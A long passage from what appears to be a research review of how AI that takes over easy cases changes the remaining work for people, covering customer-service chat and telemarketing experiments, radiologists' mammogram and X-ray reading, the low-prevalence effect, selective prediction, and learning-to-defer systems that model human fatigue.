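The gain is also surprisingly large given how little the AI helped. Each worker supervised about 38 eligible chats over 17 days (11,507 in total), and the AI finished only about a third of them alone. With three chats open at a time, most of a worker's own chats would not have overlapped with one the AI was running. For the average to rise by 0.091 points, the chats that did overlap would have had to improve by several times that much. Analyzing the data by hour instead of by day gives a gain of 0.058 points. The true gain may be closer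 to the bottom of the original estimate's margin of error, about 0.03 points, but there is still no sign that the other chats got worse.

### What happened when the AI needed help

To see where the eligible chats went wrong, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of them by how they ended. They matched each one to a chat that a control worker had handled from start to finish. They matched on the type of issue, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. Two programs monitored the AI's chats. One detected questions beyond the AI's abilities, which led to *technical* escalations, and the other detected frustration, which led to *emotional* escalations.

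| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers returning within 7 days | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over without an alert | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

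The duration figures come from a regression on the logarithm of duration, and Wang and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate enough only for small changes. When converted correctly, the coefficients correspond to chats about 50% longer for emotional escalations and about 48% shorter for chats that the AI finished alone.

In technical escalations, where a worker took over because the customer asked something the AI couldn't handle, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat, but the chat took roughly a fifth longer. Passing a case from AI to a person therefore does not always make the case worse.

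Emotional escalations took much longer and left more problems unsolved. But the durations include the AI's part of the chat, so they do not show how long workers spent on them. Workers who took over after an emotional escalation sent an average of 8.9 messages, while the average chat in the whole experiment contained 13.8. The comparison is rough because the overall average includes many complicated problems with orders, but it suggests that workers did not have to type an unusual amount in these chats, even if the chats were unpleasant.

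Given how common each outcome was, chats that the AI finished without a worker account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings. Ratings for these chats were 0.86 points lower, even though customers were no more likely to return. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the AI communicated. Emotional escalations lowered ratings only slightly more, by 0.93 points, so the increase in returning customers is better evidence than the ratings that the handover itself went badly.

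Even these figures are likely to overstate how much harm the AI and the late handover did. A chat counted as an emotional escalation only if the customer got frustrated during it, but the researchers could match chats only on what they knew at the start. Some of these customers would have become frustrated with a person too, perhaps because Taobao's rules did not allow the refund they wanted. Their matches in the control group had chats that began in a similar way, but many of those customers probably stayed calm.

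### Whether workers gave up on angry customers

Wang and colleagues found that workers put in less effort after emotional escalations than after other kinds. They relate this to *learned helplessness*, the theory that people stop trying after learning that nothing they do changes the outcome. If they are right, the finding matters for burnout, which includes detachment from the people one serves.

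Emotional and technical escalations differed most clearly in how often workers took the initiative, which they did in 44% of emotional escalations and more than 57% of technical ones. These figures come from a language model that graded the transcripts, and its grades largely matched those of human graders on a sample of 500. Workers also sent about a tenth fewer messages after emotional escalations. The other gaps are small. Workers took 21.0 seconds to reply after emotional escalations and 20.0 after technical ones, and had 5.1 exchanges with the customer instead of 5.5, with overlapping margins of error in both cases. On a three-point scale, they scored 1.71 for offering solutions after emotional escalations and 1.86 after technical ones. Their empathy scores were practically the same, which one would not expect if they had become detached.

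Workers took part in about five exchanges per case in both emotional and technical escalations. They accounted for 43% of the exchanges in emotional cases and 65% in technical ones, mainly because the AI handled roughly seven exchanges before handing over an emotional case and roughly three before handing over a technical one.

The grading may also have widened the gaps. The instructions were to give low scores when a chat contained little evidence, so a customer who left early could lower the worker's score. The AI may already have asked the obvious questions and offered the standard solution, leaving the worker fewer ways to show initiative.

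Learned helplessness also takes repeated failure, but the workers with the AI had only about three emotional escalations each in 17 days (972 in total). They could have learned to give up from earlier angry customers, but then the AI would not be the cause. A simpler explanation is that workers saw a long, angry transcript and correctly judged that they couldn't do much. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could check whether individual workers' effort drops with each further emotional escalation.

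Workers who took over before any alert got better results. Ratings still fell, but by 0.52 points instead of 0.93, and there is weak evidence that fewer customers returned than in the control group. These workers put in about as much effort as they did after technical escalations. Wang and colleagues attribute the better results to timing, because workers stepped in while customers were only moderately annoyed. That seems plausible, though workers chose these chats themselves and may have picked the ones they thought they could save. Alibaba could test this by making the frustration alert more sensitive for a random half of its workers.

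### One mixed job or two specialised ones

All the workers with the AI both supervised it and served customers from start to finish. Wang and colleagues compare this with an arrangement in which some workers only supervise the AI and others only answer the remaining chats. Alibaba did not try that arrangement, so the comparison is based on argument rather than direct evidence.

Specialised supervisors might notice frustration earlier and step in more willingly. But handling one failed AI conversation after another could exhaust them emotionally, and they could gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems. In the mixed job, workers keep practising, and the time they save improves their other chats, but they may be busy with someone else when a customer starts to get angry.

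Participants in the experiment handled about 45 chats on a working day. If the escalation rate stayed the same, someone who supervised 45 AI chats a day would get about 4 emotional escalations daily, compared with about 3 in the whole 17 days of the experiment. A supervisor who doesn't write most of the messages could probably watch many more than 45 chats, and would then get more escalations. A mixed job was easy to arrange while the AI ran so few chats, but it may be harder to keep if AI takes most of them.

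The experiment does not show how such a job would affect workers. It lasted 17 days, which is too short for burnout to develop, and Alibaba collected no data on exhaustion or other measures of well-being. The AI also dates from 2024, and a current system would presumably finish more than 35% of its chats without a human. But Alibaba could then make many more chats eligible for AI, so the number of escalations per worker might go up or down.

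### Telemarketers who no longer heard the rejections

A smaller experiment changed the agents' case mix far more. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity*, Temple University's summary of research by Nan Jia, Xueming Luo and two colleagues, describes an experiment with 40 telemarketing agents, who sold credit cards by phone, and 3,144 prospective customers. The researchers randomly assigned each customer either to an all-human team or to a team in which a chatbot opened the call, used a script to find out whether the person was interested, and passed only serious prospects to an agent.

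*From Mundane to Creative*, by Luo, Jia and colleagues, reports that without the chatbot, agents spent most of their time trying to get through to customers, dealing with people who hung up, and having very short conversations. With the chatbot, almost every call they took was a real conversation. This is close to a pure selection effect, because random assignment made the two groups of customers similar and the chatbot's screening created the difference in who reached an agent. In interviews, agents also said their work had become more intense as well as more challenging, which supports the claim that a worker's hour gets harder.

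They also did better at it. With the chatbot's help, agents answered 2.33 times as many customer questions that lay outside the chatbot's training, which the researchers used as a measure of creativity. Sales nearly doubled. (Part of the first increase may come from the customers, since someone who is seriously considering a credit card probably asks more unusual questions.)

In interviews, 28 agents described the change very differently depending on their skill. The skilled agents agreed that the work was harder but said they felt elated. They used the time they saved to improve their sales scripts, and most wanted the AI to take over more of the weak calls. The less skilled agents said they felt nervous, demoralised and rejected. They felt slower than before because the customers who reached them were now more serious and harder to persuade. Many wanted the AI's share of the work to stay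 the same, fearing that the job would otherwise become even harder.

The easy cases in this experiment were not restful. Luo told Temple University (2025) that agents said the AI had taken over "90% of the boring part of the job, the rejection", which left them with more energy for harder problems. The AI dealt with the people who hung up, whereas a chatbot that answers simple bank queries takes quick, grateful customers away from agents. The effect of automation on agents' recovery time therefore depends on what the easy cases were like.

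Skill may not be the only reason for the stress. Another summary, Temple University's *Boosting Employee Creativity With AI* (2025), reports that less skilled employees felt psychologically threatened because they worried their jobs would become obsolete. An agent who fears replacement could feel demoralised even if the calls were manageable. It is also not entirely clear whether the less skilled agents did worse. Luo and colleagues write that all groups performed better on their sales calls with the AI, but also that the less skilled agents' frustration about persuading fewer customers was consistent with the sales results.

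The interviews are still the most direct evidence from any of these experiments on how workers feel, but they cover a small number of agents at one company, and nobody gave the agents a burnout questionnaire before and after the change. They suggest that the same change in case mix can encourage one worker and demoralise another, so an average across all staff could easily show no effect.

### A voice system at a telecoms company

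In both experiments, the AI reduced people's routine work, but a new system can also create work for them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its automated phone menu with a voice AI system. (This is a different team from the one that studied Taobao.) At first, customers spent longer with the machine and asked for a human agent more often. Both increases were temporary, but complaints fell and stayed lower.

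The increase in requests for human agents is uncertain. *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, an earlier version of the research that Wang, Huang and colleagues released as a working paper in 2020, reported no significant change in demand for human agents. Both versions reported that complaints fell, and that customers asked for a person more often and complained more when the software failed to understand what they were saying.

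The system replaced a menu and took no cases from agents, so the study can't show what happens to agents who lose their easy cases. It is more useful for judging whether AI makes customers angry before they reach an agent. Customers at this company complained less overall, so an AI system at the start of a call does not always leave agents with angrier customers. However, complaints to the company are not the same as abuse of agents, and the customers whom the software misunderstood were both unhappier and more likely to reach an agent.

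The effect also changed over time. With complex requests, customers seemed to learn from earlier calls how to use the system, so they complained less. If that is typical, the first weeks after a launch may be the worst for agents, and a company that measured their workload only then would overestimate the lasting effect.

### When AI advises and takes no cases

In other experiments, the AI suggested what to say and the agent decided whether to say it. The agents kept their easy cases, so these studies help show which effects come from losing those cases. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled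 became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Alibaba ran a similar test in early 2024, about half a year before its experiment with the agentic system. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents, chosen at random, for four weeks. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Chats became 1.1% shorter, and ratings rose by 0.042 points. Customers were just as likely to return with the same issue, probably because the assistant did not change what the company's rules allowed agents to offer.

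The effect again varied widely between agents. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the experiment. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers returned.

These estimates may be too large for both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated agents. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by only four weeks of ratings, and agents at the extremes of such a ranking tend to move back towards the middle even without the assistant. The regression they describe does not give each fifth of the agents its own trend over time. Its estimates are also close to the simple before-and-after changes among agents with the assistant, which were a rise of 0.80 points in the bottom fifth and a fall of 0.16 in the top fifth. A comparison with control agents who started at the same level might find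 smaller effects. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern at a different company, so the pattern is probably not just an artefact of the method.

Advice therefore seems to help weaker agents most, while in the telemarketing experiment, where the AI took over the easy part of the work, stronger agents gained most. This fits the theory that Ide summarised, in which autonomous AI favours the most knowledgeable workers and non-autonomous AI favours the least knowledgeable. The reason is that an assistant can give a weak agent the answers a strong one would give, but a chatbot that takes the simple cases leaves the weak agent with more of the cases they find difficult. Comparing the two designs among the same agents would be a better test, because selling credit cards and answering refund questions are different jobs.

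Ni and colleagues think the top agents did worse because the assistant disrupted their routines. Lost skill seems an unlikely cause after only four weeks. They estimate that a top agent who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would spend about 27% more time away on other customers' chats (a weakly significant result) and reply about 9% more slowly. In the later experiment, workers who supervised the agentic system switched away from their own chats less often. Both experiments suggest that AI can affect service by changing how people divide their attention, regardless of the quality of what it writes.

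An anonymous survey of 834 agents, which Alibaba ran five months after the experiment, gives some evidence of how the assistant affected the strain of the job. Two-thirds of agents said they tended to follow the suggestions during busy periods, and about half in complex cases, but only 28% in simple ones. The highest-ranked agents were less enthusiastic than the lowest-ranked, but two-thirds of them agreed that the suggestions made their work easier. An employer's survey after the event can't show that agents were less exhausted, but it does suggest that they turned to the assistant when they were under pressure, which would make it a natural tool to offer people who handle the remaining cases.

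A third experiment suggests a limit to this. In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), Zhang and Narayandas tested AI suggestions for agents. Ni and colleagues report that agents replied faster and customers' mood improved, partly because the agents' messages became more empathetic and informative. But Wang and colleagues note that the suggestions performed poorly when an agent had to make up for an earlier service failure. An agent who takes over from a chatbot that has frustrated the customer is in that position, and may get the least help from the AI.

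## Laboratory and reader studies of judgement on a changed mix of cases

Handling times and customer ratings measure how a conversation went, but not whether the worker decided correctly. Medical images allow a better test of workers' decisions, because researchers can pick scans with known outcomes and choose how many show disease. They can then measure how well people do both oversight jobs, which are deciding the cases AI leaves to them and checking the ones it has closed.

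### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the *prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect with baggage X-rays, driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. Searches for common targets produce more false alarms, according to Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*.

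A person who misses more targets may have become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or may now want more evidence before saying yes. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart *sensitivity*. This section calls it *discrimination*, because in medicine sensitivity means the share of diseased patients a test catches. The amount of evidence a person wants before saying yes is their *criterion*, or threshold.

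*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People discriminated targets from non-targets about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but their threshold for reporting a target was about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Professional searchers showed no clear difference from novices.

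The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every decision whether they had been right. Few jobs give such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

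Attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. This is compatible with a higher threshold for saying yes, since someone whose mind has wandered will probably give the usual answer, no. But if mind wandering is the main cause, rest breaks would be a more promising remedy than telling people to be less cautious about saying yes.

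### Two opposite predictions

The prevalence effect implies opposite errors in the two oversight jobs. People who receive the remaining cases see more true positives than before, so they should miss a smaller share of them and raise more false alarms. People who check closed cases rarely see an AI error, so they should miss a larger share of them.

A rough calculation shows how large each change might be. Suppose that every mammogram gives a radiologist some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of healthy women follow a bell curve, and impressions of women with cancer follow an identical curve 2.5 standard deviations higher. The radiologist recalls anyone above a threshold, which in ordinary screening misses 20% of cancers. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm stay the same, the best threshold moves with the odds of cancer:

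change in threshold = ln(old odds ÷ new odds) ÷ 2.5

The cancer rates in the table come from the German screening data described earlier, and the other figures follow from the formula.

| Pile of mammograms | Cancer rate | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All examinations | 1 in 160 | 20% | 4.9% |
| Remaining after AI tags the normal ones | 1 in 70 | 12% | 9.3% |
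| Tagged normal by AI | 1 in 5,800 | 72% | 0.1% |

Removing the easy cases only about doubles the cancer rate among those that remain, while the rate among the cases the AI closed is 36 times lower than in ordinary screening. Raising the threshold for the closed cases is sensible for a reader who wants to balance misses against false alarms, but it defeats the purpose of the check, which is to find the AI's mistakes.

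People don't know these rates exactly and may adjust less than the formula suggests. The calculation also assumes that discrimination stays the same, which is optimistic for both jobs. The AI has removed the most obviously normal scans, so the healthy ones that remain look more suspicious than average. A cancer that looked normal to the AI may well look normal to a person too.

### Evidence from games and clinics

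The most extreme evidence on rarity comes from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even that is far more common than one cancer in 5,800. A player with 78 things to look for may also forget what the rare ones look like, though, and a radiologist is looking for one disease. (One of the researchers, Mitroff, points out that any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself.)

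In a better test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the separate session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The mix of cases was not the only difference, since people in a study session know they are being tested and probably get fewer interruptions. But the images were the same, so the gap cannot be due to one set of cancers being easier to see.

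Not every study finds the low-prevalence effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy. If so, the problem should be worst where the AI's mistakes are subtle. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and researchers have tried several remedies, including planted test cases.

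None of these studies had people check cases that an AI had closed. In that job, workers know that a system has already judged every case normal. This could raise their threshold for calling a case abnormal, even without feedback, or make a suspicious worker look harder.

### Reading a pile that is half cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined how radiologists read a set of mammograms with many cancers. They took 758 screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, half of them from women who received a breast cancer diagnosis within two years. Three breast radiologists shared the reading, following the German screening practice of two readings and a consensus discussion. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. At least six weeks later, they read the same images again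 with a commercial AI system that scored each examination and marked suspicious regions.

| | Original screening, 2010–2013 | Study without AI | Study with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with cancer recalled (sensitivity) | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Mean reading time | Not measured | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

Without AI, the study radiologists caught 75 more cancers than the original screeners had, but they recalled 124 healthy women, compared with 6 for the original screeners. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and subconsciously lowered their threshold for recall. This matches the prediction for people who receive the cases left after AI takes the easy ones.

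A lower threshold can explain only part of the difference. Under the bell-curve model above, radiologists who discriminated as well as the original screeners could have caught 81% of the cancers while recalling about 23 healthy women. The study radiologists recalled five times as many, so they must also have been worse at telling women with cancer from healthy women. This is unsurprising, because they could not see the biopsy histories and reported symptoms that were available to the original screeners, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

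The comparison also favours the original screeners because their own decisions helped determine which women counted as having cancer. When they recalled a woman with cancer, the follow-up tests usually produced the diagnosis that put her in the cancer group. If they missed a woman's cancer and nobody found it for more than two years, she counted as healthy and their decision to clear her counted as correct.

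### What the AI did to the radiologists' threshold

With AI, the radiologists' results moved back towards those of the original screeners. They missed 39 cancers they had caught before and caught 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23, and they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening. On its own, the software flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women.

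After seeing the AI's opinion, the first reader withdrew 66 of 321 flags and the second withdrew 102 of 251, while the two together added only 6. About a third of the women whose flags were withdrawn had cancer. The readers rarely withdrew flags for calcifications (small, bright deposits) but more often did so for subtler signs such as distorted tissue. An AI tuned for an ordinary mix of cases can therefore cancel out the extra vigilance people bring to a set with more disease.

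Whether that is a loss depends heavily on how common cancer is among the cases. In this set, the radiologists avoided about 3 false alarms for each extra cancer they missed. If the same percentages held in a pile with one cancer in 70, they would avoid more than 200 for each extra miss. Real screening has even fewer cancers, about three or four per 1,000 women in North America according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. But the percentages probably would not hold, because Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence produce larger shifts in the threshold. A set that is half cancer should therefore exaggerate what happens to radiologists when one in 70 of their remaining cases is cancer. A recall in a clinic also frightens a woman and takes up appointments, which a recall in a study does not.

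The 38% fall in reading time is hard to interpret because the AI session always came second, when the radiologists had already seen every image, and because timing stopped before they described their findings. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI increased reading time from 63 to 72 seconds.

### What to tell a person when AI passes on a case

People can learn something from knowing that an AI passed them a case it did not finish, as Alibaba's workers did when an alert called them into a chat. Designers of image software must decide whether to tell users this and whether to show what the AI would have guessed.

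In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of presenting images that an AI had deferred to people, using 198 participants recruited online. Participants had to say whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI could sort most such photographs by itself and deferred on about 1%, where its score fell in an uncertain range. Each participant judged 80 deferred images: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

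Participants did best when they were told only that the AI had deferred, answering correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they got no message. Averaged over the conditions, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and showing the AI's prediction lowered it by 2.4. The researchers guess that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult, but they did not record how long anyone looked at the images.

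The prediction did harm because people tended to struggle with the same images as the AI. When the AI was right, most participants would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing its answer raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, they were close to guessing and easier to sway, and seeing its answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on people to catch an AI's errors, since people seem to be least reliable on the cases it gets wrong.

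The experiment also suggests how hard the remaining cases can be. Without help, participants were right on 58.4% of the deferred photographs, where guessing would give 50%, while volunteers who had labelled a broader set of these photographs were right about 96% of the time. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had chosen images so that the AI was wrong on half of them, but the gap is still large.

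Clinicians responded less well to a similar message. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of them or none, and the clinicians chose treatments. They handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A random half saw all of the AI's predictions. The others saw most of them, but where a prediction was wrong, a message said that the model deferred to them. (The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no real system could do, and also hid a few correct predictions to make the filter less perfect.)

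| Decisions where the AI was wrong or deferred | No AI | Prediction shown | AI deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. A visible prediction of heart failure may also have drawn attention away from the other possible causes. In the Serengeti experiment, each image had only one question, so the AI could not show a prediction for one question about an image while withholding a prediction for another.

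One weakness of this comparison is that the cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have missed more treatments later because they were tired or hurrying to finish. Fatigue or haste would fit the nearly identical rise in both groups, but would not explain why only one group gave more unneeded treatments. The rise after a deferral was also concentrated among clinicians who had never used decision-support software. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points, compared with 2 for those who had used it, but the experienced users also differed in age, sex and profession.

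The clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI had deferred, at 1.27 on average compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 with all predictions shown. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. If they are real, a deferral makes the same case feel harder, which would add to the selection effect.

### Training a system to choose who decides

A simple system passes on a case when its own confidence is low. *Learning to defer* is a more ambitious method, in which developers train the system on records of a person's past answers as well as the correct ones. It learns both to classify cases and to predict when the person would do better. The ideal rule is to pass on a case when

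chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the AI's best answer is right

Suppose each scan goes to whichever of the AI and the radiologist is more likely to be right. If the AI's confidence is 70% and the radiologist is right about 80% of similar scans, the scan goes to the radiologist. A harder scan, on which the AI's confidence is 55% and the radiologist would be right half the time, goes to the AI. People would then receive the cases they are comparatively good at, which need not be the hardest, so the selection effect could be weaker than under routing by the AI's confidence alone.

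The rule depends on a good estimate of the person's accuracy. Developers usually take this estimate from old records, made before the AI changed the mix of cases or told anyone it had deferred. The experiments above show that both changes can affect how people judge. Most versions of the rule also assume that a person's accuracy stays the same throughout a shift, and two papers from 2026 try to fix this.

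### A person who gets tired

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the system a curve for how a person's accuracy changes with the number of cases they have handled. Accuracy first rises along a quadratic curve as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one example setting with a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, drops to 85% after 75 and ends near 70%. Cases that the AI handles cause no fatigue, but each case deferred to the person leaves them with less capacity for later ones. The system learns by trial and error when to defer, while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits.

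Zhang and colleagues' system had its largest advantage over the best existing method when people tired. They tested both on photographs in 100 categories and averaged accuracy over every possible split of the work between AI and person. Their system scored 79.7% and the existing method 77.3% when the person did not tire, compared with 76.2% and 71.6% under normal fatigue.

All of these people were simulated, even in the paper's section headed "Real-world Human Studies". That section used a published curve, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, to model a simulated expert classifying images of colon tissue. The results show that the method works if people tire roughly as the curve describes.

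The curve also counts every case as equally tiring, which leaves out the main concern about the remaining cases. In the model, a person who handles 50 hard cases ends up exactly as tired as one who handles 50 easy ones, so an AI that takes the easy half of the work can only leave people less tired. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive load varies with complexity and plan to include this later. The model also has no recovery within a session, so it cannot show whether an occasional easy case would help.

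### A person whose accuracy changes unpredictably

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use a recurrent neural network to track a person's accuracy without assuming that it follows a particular curve. The network carries information forward from one case to the next. For each new case, it receives the image or text and whether the person was right on the last case the system passed to them. The system can then send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy has dropped and more when it recovers.

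The strongest evidence comes from three real people who had each labelled 200 small photographs for an earlier project. When the researchers replayed those answers in their original order, the new system was more accurate than one that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the people never worked with the system, the replay can't show whether they would have tired more slowly if it had spared them some of the photographs.

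The other tests used simulated experts. For chest X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of a radiologist's working week from a study of fatigue in trainees and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's score for ranking diseased images above healthy ones rose from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the researchers exaggerated the pattern, the size of that gain is weak evidence of the gain in a real hospital. For hate speech detection, they invented three curves for the moderator's accuracy, and the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

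Most of the benefit came from learning the typical pattern in advance. In the simulations based on the photograph labellers, withholding all feedback about whether the person had been right lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated person suddenly got worse in a way that was absent from the system's training data. An employer with good records of how accuracy varies over a shift might therefore get most of the gain from a timetable, without scoring each worker's recent decisions.

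That would avoid one risk Mou and colleagues raise, that an employer could use such scores to monitor individual workers. They also warn that the AI takes over more cases whenever it rates a person as unreliable, which reduces human oversight and leaves fewer people able to notice if the AI is wrong. The system also measures a person's performance only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired moderator, it cannot detect that the moderator has recovered.

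## Measured workload in call centres, breast screening and content moderation

The simulated experts in the fatigue experiments grew equally tired from every case. Real cases vary in how tiring they are, and employers can measure part of this variation because hospital and contact-centre software logs how long each case stays open. These logs are good evidence on whether the remaining cases take longer than the ones the AI removes, but weaker evidence on whether an hour of work has become harder, because they measure time rather than effort.

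### Reading times in German breast screening

Eisemann and colleagues recorded how long radiologists spent on each examination when they used the AI software.

| Type of examination | Median reading time | Mean reading time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tagged normal | 16 seconds | 39 seconds |
| No tag and no alert | 30 seconds | 67 seconds (together with alerts) |
| Safety-net alert | 99 seconds | Included above |

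At these mean times, if the software closed the 56.7% of examinations it tagged as normal, radiologists would save 43% of their reading time. Their mean time per examination would rise 31%, from 51 to 67 seconds.

Eisemann and colleagues describe this scenario as a 56.7% reduction in workload. The number of examinations falls by that much, but the time needed falls by less because the examinations removed are the quick ones.

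The means are more than twice the medians, so a few very long readings must be pulling them up. Some of these readings probably included interruptions. Norwegian screening records include one reading recorded as lasting 4 hours and 47 minutes. Interruptions add about the same time to easy and hard scans, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Repeating the calculation with medians gives a 41% saving and a 36% rise, though medians don't strictly combine in this way.

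A second problem is that some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest. For part of the study, the AI software could not enlarge all four images of a patient at once, and the two programs did not display each other's markings well in consensus conferences. Eisemann and colleagues could time only the readings done with AI support, so the 67-second mean leaves out many of the harder scans. If radiologists switched mainly when a scan needed a closer look, the true gap in reading time is larger.

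These radiologists had also separated the easy work from the hard work themselves. The software had a tab that showed only examinations tagged as normal, one after another, for fast reading. The radiologists still had all their cases, but anyone who used the tab would read a run of quick scans and then a run of slow ones.

The slowest examinations were those with a safety-net alert, which appeared when a radiologist had cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious. Alerts appeared on 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer, about one for every 11 alerts. The AI created a new kind of hard case, in which radiologists have to reconsider their own decisions. But alerts appeared on fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, so they account for under a second of the average reading time.

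### How much the normal tag speeds people up

Part of the gap between 39 and 67 seconds may come from the tag itself rather than the scans. The German data can't show whether it does, because nobody timed the control group.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital as they read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. AI software scored every image, but the radiologists could not see its results for two of those months.

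| Mean reading time | AI results hidden | AI results visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI found nothing abnormal | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

Even when the AI's results were hidden, people took 5.3 seconds longer to read the images it had flagged as abnormal than the others. When the results were visible, the gap grew to 7.8 seconds. About two-thirds of that gap therefore reflects a real difference between the images, and the rest comes from people speeding up when the AI has found nothing.

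If the tag had the same relative effect in Germany, readers would have spent about 47 seconds on each normal-tagged mammogram without it. Compared with screening without AI, closing these mammograms would then save 48% of reading time and make the average remaining reading about 20% longer, rather than 31%.

This adjustment is rough. Abnormal X-rays made up 44.5% of the images radiologists read in the months without AI, compared with 37.4% in the months with it. Shin and colleagues suggest that people who could see the scores may have picked the easier images from the worklist. The researchers also discarded readings longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, which probably removed more hard images than easy ones. They cite an earlier study at a health screening centre, where normal X-rays took longer to read with AI and abnormal ones took less time.

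### Why a cautious threshold changes little

The size of the selection effect also depends on how many cases an organisation lets the AI close. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran commercial software on X-rays from two Dutch hospitals and compared its results with the judgement of three chest radiologists. At the vendor's default threshold, the software would have removed 36% of the X-rays from the radiologists' workload, but 28 of the 753 images it called normal showed urgent findings. At a more cautious threshold, it would have removed only 15%, and 4 of the 314 images it called normal showed urgent findings, including a CT-confirmed mass near the root of the lung.

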